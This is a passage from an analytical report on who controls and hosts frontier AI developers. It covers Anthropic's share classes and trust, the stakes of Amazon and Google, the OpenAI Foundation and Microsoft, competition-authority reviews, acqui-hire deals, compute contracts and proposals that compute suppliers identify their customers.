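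Outsiders also could not read the trust's governing agreement until the listing. Anthropic attached it to the October filing, together with the co-founders' agreement, a list of subsidiaries and many commercial contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits. Two of them are irrevocable proxies, which permanently let one person vote another's shares. They give Dario Amodei the votes of two charities that own Anthropic stock. Under the securities definition he is a beneficial owner of those shares, although the charities would receive the money from any sale.

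### Who controls Anthropic

Based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which include some stock options, the seven co-founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of the company, so there are about 13.3 billion shares and the founders own about 13 percent. Those Amazon shares are also about a third of Class N, so there are about 5.7 billion Class N shares and 7.6 billion Class A shares. The founders' shares are therefore a little over a fifth of Class A. Together with the Class F share, they give the founders roughly 60 percent of ordinary votes.

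Each Anthropic co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity in the company. If they do so and nothing else changes, the gap between their ownership and their voting power will widen. Together they will own less than 3 percent of the company and still decide any ordinary vote on which four of them agree.

Under the FTC's merger rules, however, the founders do not control Anthropic. When different classes of shares elect different directors, the rules multiply a holder's share of the votes in each class by the fraction of the board that the class elects. The trust has all the votes for four of the seven seats, which gives it 57 percent. The Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of the votes for the other three, which gives it about 21 percent, and the founders' Class A shares raise that only to about 26 percent. Because the trust has more than half, it would be Anthropic's parent for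 merger purposes. The trust probably has no parent of its own, since the trustees elect their successors.

Nasdaq similarly calls a company "controlled" when one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. KSL attributes Anthropic's controlled status to the trust's power over the board. This status exempts Anthropic from some rules about independent directors, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors.

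Under the looser securities test, the founders and the trust probably both have control. The founders can decide shareholder votes, two of them run the company day to day, and the trust can replace a majority of the board that supervises them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* points out that the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

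The commentator thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the shares staff have pledged to charity. Rijo notes that an employee who joins a rival loses these votes. If thezvi is right, the trust controls the board only while the founders and enough employees do not unite against it, and neither a share register nor the 57 percent figure would show that.

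Each body therefore has power over different decisions. The founders would decide the shareholder vote needed to sell the company. The board decides whether to dismiss the chief executive, so the trust ultimately controls that decision. Managers would normally decide whether to stop a training run, and none of the five classes votes on that directly.

### What Amazon and Google own

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest outside shareholders. On the day trading began, they held 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, all in Class N shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the holdings were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion.

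| Holder | Share of all stock | Ordinary votes | Directors it can elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Four |
| Founder LLC | None | 50.1 percent | Three |
| Class A holders, including the founders | About 57 percent | 49.9 percent | None without the LLC |
| Amazon | 14.6 percent | None | None |
| Google | 13.4 percent | None | None |
| Other Class N holders | About 15 percent | None | None |

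Class N shares convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Such a buyer of Amazon's stake would therefore get votes that Amazon itself can never cast, but would gain little from those votes while the Class F share exists.

Contracts also limit the size of both holdings, but press accounts of the limits conflict. NDTV Profit describes Amazon's ownership as capped at 12 percent, which seems inconsistent with its 14.6 percent holding. Lichtenberg reports that the limit applies to Amazon's convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Amazon may convert them only while its stake is no higher than 12 percent. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon is converting some preferred shares as well as notes, which may explain how its stake passed the limit. Alternatively, the contract may calculate the percentage from a broader count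 of Anthropic's shares.

In its amendment of 17 November, Anthropic disclosed that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The cap is weak evidence that Anthropic can restrict Amazon, because Amazon could have waived it. If every note were converted, Amazon would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic.

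Google's ceiling is 14.99 percent, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Google came closer to it by buying another $10 billion of Class N shares at the time of the listing.

Before the filing, Amazon did not disclose its percentage, and Fortune (2026) could offer only estimates in the "mid-to-high teens". Court documents in the US government's case against Google's search business had revealed in early 2025 that Google held a 14 percent stake, that the stake was capped and that it carried no votes. Most smaller investors fall below the 5 percent threshold for the ownership table, so the stakes of firms such as Menlo Ventures and ICONIQ Capital are still known only from press reports.

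Amazon and Google might also have influence over Anthropic through contracts. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors at the same time, and buys much of its computing from them. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic published its financing agreements with Amazon and Google but, as Rijo shows, blacked out the revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding and the computing milestones that release Amazon's. The published text shows that the investors may withhold money but not what Anthropic must do to receive it. The missing terms matter because the securities test counts power "by contract".

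### Anthropic on New York's ownership list

Anthropic's own revenue makes it a large frontier developer, so it must file New York's disclosure statement by 1 January 2027. The listing six weeks before that date changes what the statement must contain.

As a private company, Anthropic would have had to file the 5 percent list, with its five-year history. That list would have included Amazon, Google and the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose administrators sold a stake of about 8 percent in 2024. It might also have included some founders and early backers whose shares were a larger part of the company when it was smaller. As a listed company, Anthropic has to file only the 50 percent list.

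Whether anyone appears on it depends again on how the state reads "beneficially own":

| What the state counts | Highest figure | 50 percent list |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, or a claim on profits | Amazon, 14.6 percent | Nobody |
| Ordinary votes | Founder LLC, 50.1 percent | Founder LLC |
| Votes for directors, weighted by seats | The trust, 57 percent | The trust |

The first reading is the natural one for a form about owners, but it leaves the list empty. The Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of the votes but only one of about 13.3 billion shares and no claim on profits, so a 50 percent ownership threshold would miss it.

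The LLC only narrowly qualifies under the second reading, and Anthropic's lawyers could contest this, because the 50.1 percent does not apply to the election of four directors. If they succeeded and the state did not adopt the third reading, the list would again be empty. Even a list that included the LLC would provide little information, because the LLC's name identifies none of its seven members and no single member controls it.

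The prospectus contains most of the missing information, so the gap matters little to a researcher in this case. Anthropic will have to keep reporting large holdings to the SEC, but an official who consulted only the state's records could conclude that nobody controls the company.

### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later put its commercial work into a subsidiary. Since a restructuring on 28 October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that owns the business. On that date the Foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27 percent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. OpenAI has since sold new shares, so all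 these percentages have probably changed.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group because it alone appoints the directors and can remove them. Under the FTC's method, it has 100 percent of the relevant voting power, although Microsoft held a larger stake when the structure took effect. The Foundation's position resembles that of Anthropic's trust, except that it chooses the whole board and has a very large financial interest in the company's success.

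The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's business belonged to one. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection and California's signed a memorandum of understanding, both in return for commitments. The main ones are these:

- On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
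- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to and including halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend OpenAI Group's board as an observer but may not be a member of it.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, must not sit on OpenAI Group's board.
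- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These commitments are unusually helpful evidence on who can stop a model, because most companies do not publicly name a body with that authority, while OpenAI has made a written promise about its own to two state governments. Rosenbacke and colleagues also require that the people with authority hear of a problem in time, which depends on what OpenAI's staff report to the committee. The two boards overlapped almost completely when the commitments were made, and the rule about separate directors requires only two exceptions to that overlap, so many of the people who supervise OpenAI Group for the Foundation also sit on the board they supervise.

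Microsoft has no right to appoint directors to OpenAI Group. Its influence comes from its shares and contracts. Under the October 2025 agreement, it may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI develops artificial general intelligence, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, before then. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In April 2026, the companies amended the agreement to make Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company.

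Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models would survive a sale of its shares, so an investigator who looked only at shareholdings could miss it. The licence also lets Microsoft run the models for its own customers, which voting shares would not. If the OpenAI Foundation ordered a model withdrawn, the order would also have to cover Microsoft's copies, and whether it could depends on a contract that the companies have published only in summary.

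While OpenAI stays private, New York's 5 percent list should include both the Foundation and Microsoft, without showing which one controls the company. If OpenAI went public and the state counted ownership stakes, neither would come near 50 percent and the list would be empty.

### What the competition authorities found

Competition authorities can compel companies to hand over contracts and internal messages that are not in any register. Two of them used these powers to examine different questions about the links between AI developers and cloud companies.

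In January 2024, the FTC opened a study under Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of anything. It sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic. Its staff published a report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

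The staff found that the cloud companies had gained sizeable equity stakes and rights to a share of revenue, along with some consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, and the partners exchanged sensitive technical and business information. The staff worried that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could deprive other start-ups of computing power and engineers.

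Studies of this kind apply no legal test for control, and the report reached no conclusion on whether any cloud company controlled a developer. To protect confidential information, it also often described a term without identifying the partnership it came from. The report is therefore good evidence that investors in AI labs obtain rights beyond their shares, but it is a weak basis for judging what Amazon in particular could do in 2025. Two commissioners objected that part of the report was speculative, and the Commission brought no case based on it. Lichtenberg reports that Khan, who has since left the agency, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

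The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to apply a test, because it can review a deal only if the law counts it as a merger. Two businesses must have come under common ownership or control, and the deal must be big enough in the UK. British law recognises three levels of control:

- Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy substantially.
- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice without a majority of the votes.
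- A controlling interest normally means more than half of the votes.

Material influence is a much lower threshold than any of the US tests. The CMA presumes that an investor with more than 25 percent of the votes has it, and may examine holdings of 15 percent or more. It can also find material influence with fewer votes, or none, if board seats or commercial dependence have the same effect. A move from one level of control to the next counts as a new merger.

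| Deal | Decision | Finding on control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft acquired part of Inflection's business | A merger, which the CMA cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | None needed | Too small in the UK to review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | No change of control to review |

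The CMA spent fifteen months on the Microsoft and OpenAI case. It looked at Microsoft's investment, its supply of computing and its part in the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, which by 2025 was too late to review, so the remaining issue was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA thought it had not, partly because OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft's computers. It added that the decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

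Google's shares in Anthropic had no votes, and Google had no seat on the board. The CMA also considered whether Anthropic depended on Google for computing or distribution, and found that it did not depend on Google enough to give Google influence. In the Amazon case, Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any relevant UK market was below 25 percent, so the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. The decision therefore does not show that Amazon lacks influence.

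The CMA would probably reach a different conclusion on size today. The turnover threshold has been £100 million since January 2025, and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so even one percent of that from British customers would far exceed the threshold. The CMA would then have to consider Amazon's influence. Amazon holds no votes in Anthropic, but it supplies and funds the company and resells its products, and Anthropic earns almost half its revenue through cloud marketplaces. The CMA would also need something new in the relationship to review. Google's stake is capped at 14.99 percent, just below the level at which the CMA may examine a voting stake, although Google's shares carry no votes.

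In early 2026, the British government responded to complaints from business by consulting on making the tests for material influence and market share more predictable. A narrower test would reassure investors, but it would leave fewer partnerships open to the only kind of inquiry that has reached a formal finding on who influences OpenAI.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the model

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, the start-up that made the chatbot Pi, including two of its three founders. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. It bought no shares in Inflection, which stayed in business under a new chief executive.

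The CMA nevertheless decided that this was a merger. It reasoned that a business can consist of a team with its know-how and the right to use what the team has made, and Microsoft had obtained both. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition authority also concluded that the arrangement could count as a merger, but it could not act because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

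Other companies have made similar deals:

| Buyer and start-up | Date | What the buyer obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Founders, part of the staff and a licence |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Founders, part of the staff and a non-exclusive licence |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | The chief executive, some staff and a 49 percent non-voting stake |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | The chief executive, some staff and a non-exclusive licence |
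| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | The founder, senior staff and a non-exclusive licence |

Because of their form, these deals fall outside several reporting rules. US law requires companies to notify the government before large purchases of voting shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally does not, and employees do not count as assets. Meta's stake in Scale AI was just below half and carried no votes, so it did not give Meta control under the FTC's rules.

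A company register does not show these deals because they change none of the details it records. Suppose Overby Cloud hires all of Tarn Lab's researchers and takes a non-exclusive licence to its model. Tarn Holdings still owns all of Tarn Lab, which keeps its name, its registered office and perhaps its directors. Under SB 53, Tarn Lab is still the frontier developer, though nobody there could now assess or repair the model. Overby has the researchers and a copy of the weights, but it does not become a frontier developer until it does frontier training of its own.

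Google's deal with Windsurf shows that an ownership register can badly mislead. Google hired the people who had led Windsurf's research, and within days another company, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf. The ownership records correctly lead to Cognition, even though the research leaders had moved to Google.

An investigator has to look elsewhere for such deals. The start-up usually announces a change of chief executive, and the buyer's accounts may include a large payment for intellectual property. Research papers and patent applications show when authors change employer. None of these sources gives the terms of the licence, such as whether the buyer received the weights or may train them further. The CMA could find out what Microsoft had received from Inflection because it could demand the documents. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US FTC, said in January 2026 that the agency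 would examine whether companies use such deals to avoid merger review.

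## Evidence from compute contracts and data centres: who hosts the models

The trust and the founders control Anthropic, but other companies own nearly all the machines that train and run Claude. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its principal office address does not show where the machines are, because it is a private mailbox in San Francisco, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An investigator has to use supply contracts and data centre records to find out where Claude runs.

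### Four kinds of host

The "host" of a model can mean the company that owns the building, owns the chips, operates the cloud service, or holds the weights in usable form. Developers encrypt stored weights, so a company that has the file but not the key cannot run the model. Google fills all four roles for most of its Gemini models, while four unrelated companies may fill them for Claude.

| Position | What the company can see | What it can stop | Example among Anthropic's partners |
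|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Electricity use, heat, who enters | Power and access, within the terms of the lease | Theseus Infrastructure |
| Owner of the chips | Rent payments, and the equipment's location if the lease requires it | Use of the chips, usually only after a default | A new company that will buy Broadcom chips |
| Operator of the cloud service | Which customer uses how many chips, for how long, and how much data moves | The customer's account | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX |
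| Holder of usable weights | Requests and answers, when it runs the model | Its own copy, which it could also alter or duplicate | Anthropic, and Amazon for its Bedrock service |

In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus, a platform that will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic on long terms. Its owners are GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and funds run by Macquarie, an Australian asset manager. A landlord like this knows how much electricity a site uses and might be able to guess whether the site is training models or serving customers, but it couldn't tell one model from another. Training makes thousands of chips work and pause together, so the load can swing sharply, while serving many customers at once usually gives a smoother load.

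The company that owns the chips may never send anyone to the data centre. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are putting $63 billion into a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stopped paying, the new company could take the equipment back, but few other customers could use these chips. Broadcom has therefore promised to cover part of any loss, up to about $43 billion.

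The cloud service operator knows the most about the customer's work because it meters the chips and hours used and carries the data in and out, but it may not know what the work is. Whether it can also read the model's weights depends on the equipment. An ordinary machine keeps decrypted weights in memory while a model runs, and an administrator might be able to reach them there. Some newer chips encrypt that memory.

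It can be hard to tell who operates a data centre. Under its newer approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings that others run for it. Global Data Center Hub reports that the prospectus names Fluidstack USA I Inc. as a provider of data-centre development and operations. The researcher Lockwood's notes have a question mark beside the idea that Fluidstack also installs and operates the chips. Lockwood also records that Google will cover Fluidstack's leases if Fluidstack can't pay, so Google may have money at risk in buildings it neither owns nor runs.

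Anthropic is probably not the only company that holds the weights of Claude. Amazon sells Claude and other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to Bedrock's documentation, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its own staff operate and the models' makers cannot enter. If so, Amazon has working copies of Claude, and an order to withdraw Claude would have to cover those copies, just as an order to withdraw an OpenAI model would have to cover Microsoft's.

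### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's listing documents are the best public evidence of who its operators and chip lessors are. The amounts changed between versions of the documents, so the table gives a date for each row.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the commitment can end | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Mostly non-cancellable; Anthropic pays any shortfall | 2 November |
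| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for an uncorrected serious breach by Amazon; Anthropic pays any shortfall | 2 November |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | For Microsoft's breach, or block by block if Microsoft fails to deliver | 2 November |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default | September draft; same amount on 26 October |
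| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | By either side on 90 days' notice, after periods ending in January and March 2027 | 26 October; unchanged on 10 November |

The three cloud rows come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, an investment newsletter article. The Broadcom terms come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft.

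In that September draft, the minimum for Google was $111.1 billion, the minimum for Microsoft $31.4 billion and the ceiling for SpaceX $84.5 billion. By 26 October they had risen to $114.5 billion, $44.9 billion and $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google's figure rose again a week later. A reader comparing October and November articles might think Anthropic had signed a new deal with Google when it had only amended an old one.

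The published totals vary even more because they measure different things. The $518 billion in the September reports adds up six partners' deals, including more than $20 billion of computing from the chipmaker AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reaches a higher figure by adding $417 billion of signed agreements to an estimate for later years. The 2 November version gives $895.4 billion for commitments of every kind. The 10 November version raises this to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due by September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

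Even the largest total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements with no fixed price, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Much of this is probably for Google's own chips, for which Anthropic separately estimates $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031. The table of obligations was blank in the first confidential draft, five further drafts and the first public version, so outsiders could not have checked the total before November.

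Some of the commitments may also fall through. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 percent, can still be cancelled or depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits. If the cloud company Lambda doesn't secure a lease on a building, $34.9 billion of its deal lapses. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its best efforts to raise the money. An investigator who listed Lambda and Nscale as hosts today could be wrong about both.

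A firm commitment does not prove hosting either. Anthropic owes the cloud companies their minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines, so it could pay Google for years and run little there. But it has a strong reason to use what it has paid for, especially since it says it is short of computing power.

### SpaceX as supplier and competitor

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that xAI built to train Grok. The announcement put that capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips but gave no price. Two weeks later, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, with a reduced fee in May and June, and that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026).

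The final prospectus in June added that notice could come only after the first three months and gave the number of chips as about 325,000. At full price that is roughly $3,850 per chip per month, or a little over $5 an hour. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compare this with Anthropic's own filing in October, after the companies had amended the deal:

| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's filing, October |
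|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, expected in December |
| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Last year of the term | 2029 | 2029 |
| Earliest notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since June, so a researcher relying only on SpaceX's documents would still be using the old terms. In its third-quarter report, SpaceX attributes 34.5 percent of revenue, about $5.0 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg reported on 29 October that this was Anthropic. The amounts are consistent with that report, as Anthropic recorded $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the same quarter without naming the supplier.

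The notice clause also explains why SpaceX did not file the contract itself as an exhibit. US rules require a company to file an ordinary commercial contract only if the company's business substantially depends on it. When the SEC asked about this in May, SpaceX replied that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. That answer was easier to defend in June, when Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX's total revenue averaged about $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter, so the $3.1 billion a month due from December would be a very large part of its business.

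The seller is SpaceX.AI LLC, formerly X.AI LLC, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. That company may also have trained Grok. If so, one legal entity trains its own frontier model and runs the machines for a competitor's model. It may not own those machines, since SpaceX leases some of its chips from Valor through a different subsidiary.

SpaceX can see how much capacity Anthropic uses and when. From January it can also give notice to end Anthropic's access to part of that capacity, which it could then use for Grok. The filing gives only the months in which the protected periods end, so notice at the first opportunity would end one agreement between early and late April 2027 and the other between late May and late June. Anthropic can leave on the same terms, and has told investors that it plans to replace costly short-term computing with its own leased capacity.

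A summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts that circulated online in November claimed that Anthropic's compute deal with SpaceX would not continue past mid-2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that neither company confirmed the claim, and that Musk said SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

Ninety days' notice would be far too slow to stop a dangerous model, so the important safety question is whether SpaceX may suspend the service immediately, and on what grounds. The terms quoted from the two companies' filings cover price, duration and notice, but not suspension.

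### Where Anthropic trained a given model

The contracts identify Anthropic's suppliers but do not link any of them to a particular version of Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic treats its computing as a single shared resource and does not publish how much of the work goes to each type of chip. Its own software distributes work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

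The wording of the deals is a weak guide to who hosts the models. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Amazon's capacity, up to 5 gigawatts, is for both training and running Claude. Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider" at the time, yet Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is larger and runs for a shorter period.

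The accounts show how Anthropic divides its computing by purpose. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 percent of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and at least 66 percent on training, research and internal use. An investigator looking for unreleased models would therefore want to examine the machines that are not used to serve customers, but the accounts do not give their locations.

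Dates can at least rule out some training sites. Anthropic gained access to Colossus in May 2026, so it cannot have used that site to train any model released earlier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the month Microsoft's commitment began, so it almost certainly didn't train that model on capacity from the commitment.

The list of named suppliers is also much shorter than the full list. *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, in The Indian Express, reports dozens of contracts, some with former cryptocurrency miners, and more than 3.5 gigawatts of total capacity expected this year. The public mostly learns the locations of data centres second-hand. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by the investment platform Augment, repeats reports of sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. These reports are leads to check against local records, and they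 don't show whether Claude's weights are at any of the sites.

### How outsiders map sites and chips

Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need land, water, transformers and often their own generators, each of which leaves a record with a local authority. Epoch AI publishes a dataset of the largest AI data centres based mainly on such records and on satellite photographs. Its analysts usually start from a company announcement or a local news story, find the site in satellite photographs, and compare photographs from different dates to follow the construction.

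They then estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the heat that the fans can remove, judged from their number and size, roughly indicates the site's power. Dividing that power by the power each chip needs gives an approximate number of chips. Photographs don't show fan speeds, and Epoch has warned that the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice the estimate or as little as half. A permit or a company's own figure can narrow that range.

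When Epoch launched the dataset in November 2025, it estimated that the sites held about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. An earlier dataset by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues covered about 500 AI supercomputers, an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global capacity. Both are skewed towards large, publicly reported sites, so an ordinary rented data centre hosting a model would probably appear in neither. Epoch lists owners and users separately and marks its confidence in each, and investigators could usefully do the same.

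Epoch estimates who owns AI chips by starting from sales. Its analysts divide a chipmaker's revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, convert different types into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and assign them to buyers using company statements, capital spending and industry reports. Each step adds uncertainty, so Epoch reports the results as ranges. It estimated that Google owned the largest share at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total.

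A list of who owns AI chips is good evidence of who could cut off computing power in a crisis, but poor evidence of who has capable models. Google's total includes chips that Anthropic rents, and Anthropic could train some of the most capable models in the world while owning almost no chips.

### Colossus 1 as a worked example

Air-pollution permits can show where a subsidiary operates when company accounts don't, as with Colossus 1. SpaceX's accounts connect a subsidiary called CTC Property LLC to a data-centre campus without giving the campus's address. The permit that Shelby County, which includes Memphis, issued in July 2025 names CTC Property as the company allowed to run gas turbines at Colossus 1. Across the state line in Southaven, another subsidiary, MZX Tech LLC, applied to Mississippi's regulators to run 41 turbines.

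The permits alone would have given the wrong number of turbines. xAI had applied to run 15 in Memphis. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned aerial photographs that showed 35, and a heat-sensing camera showed 33 of them running. The permit later covered 15, with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. Adding the 150 megawatts of grid power that the regional power company had approved in 2024 gives 397 megawatts. This is about a third more than the 300 that Anthropic announced a year later. The difference is unsurprising, because operators install spare capacity and replace temporary generators.

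Estimating the number of chips from a site's power adds another error. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip. Adding a third for networking, cooling and losses brings this to 1.7 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would supply about 176,000 chips. Anthropic announced over 220,000, so this estimate is at least 20 percent too low. This may be because the site contains other types of chip, the servers do not all draw their maximum power, or the 300 megawatts excludes cooling.

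An estimate accurate to within a factor of two is usually good enough to tell whether a site could train a frontier model, but photographs can't show whose model it is. Colossus 1 would have looked much the same from above before and after May 2026, when its capacity passed from xAI to Anthropic, and neither the permit nor the land changed hands as part of the deal. An investigator needed Anthropic's announcement to date the change.

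### Making suppliers identify their customers

Several proposals would have suppliers of computing power tell governments what outsiders cannot see. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for rules like those banks follow, under which suppliers would verify the identity of their largest customers, keep records, and report customers whose use of computing power passes a threshold. In a 2024 paper, Heim and other colleagues added that suppliers could also secure weights and data, check what developers report, and withhold computing power from developers that break the rules.

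California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down its work promptly. If the bill had been law in May 2026, SpaceX would have had to be able to stop Anthropic's work at Colossus at short notice. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such requirement.

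In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered Anthropic's use of Amazon's machines because it applied only to foreign customers. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025. Current US rules on cloud computing focus on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad.

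A supplier can tell from its billing records, without reading a customer's data, whether that customer has had enough computing to train a frontier model. An H100 performs almost 10^15 operations a second at best. If training achieves 40 percent of that, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 13 days on the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1. The supplier can't tell from those records whether the customer did train such a model, because the same chips might have spent those days answering users' questions. Patterns of network traffic and power use would help to distinguish training from answering questions.

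A customer could also divide its work between suppliers. Anthropic uses at least four, and no single supplier's records would show its total use. The government would have to combine the suppliers' records, as it would for a training run split between sister companies.

The main objection to these schemes is confidentiality. Anthropic already warns investors that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and all of them sell competing models. A duty to find out what a customer is training would give SpaceX a legal reason to ask Anthropic about its plans. A law could reduce the problem by requiring suppliers to report only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours used, which they already record for billing, and requiring the developer to tell the government directly what the chips are used for.

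Cost is less of a problem if the threshold is high enough, because few customers buy millions of chip-days. But small suppliers such as former cryptocurrency miners have less experience of checking customers than Amazon has, and a large customer can hide by buying through several companies. Writing about models already in use, Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without suitable incentives. They also note that users expect their requests to stay private, which is a good reason to limit any such duty to metering use and identifying customers.

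Suppliers in other countries could remain outside the scheme, and customers who disliked it could move to them. The very largest developers are less likely to move because they have trouble finding enough chips anywhere. Suppliers would also have to find out which corporate group each customer belongs to. If Tarn Studio rented the machines, Overby Cloud would have to ask about its group before it could add Tarn Lab's use to the total.

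### Which model a reseller runs

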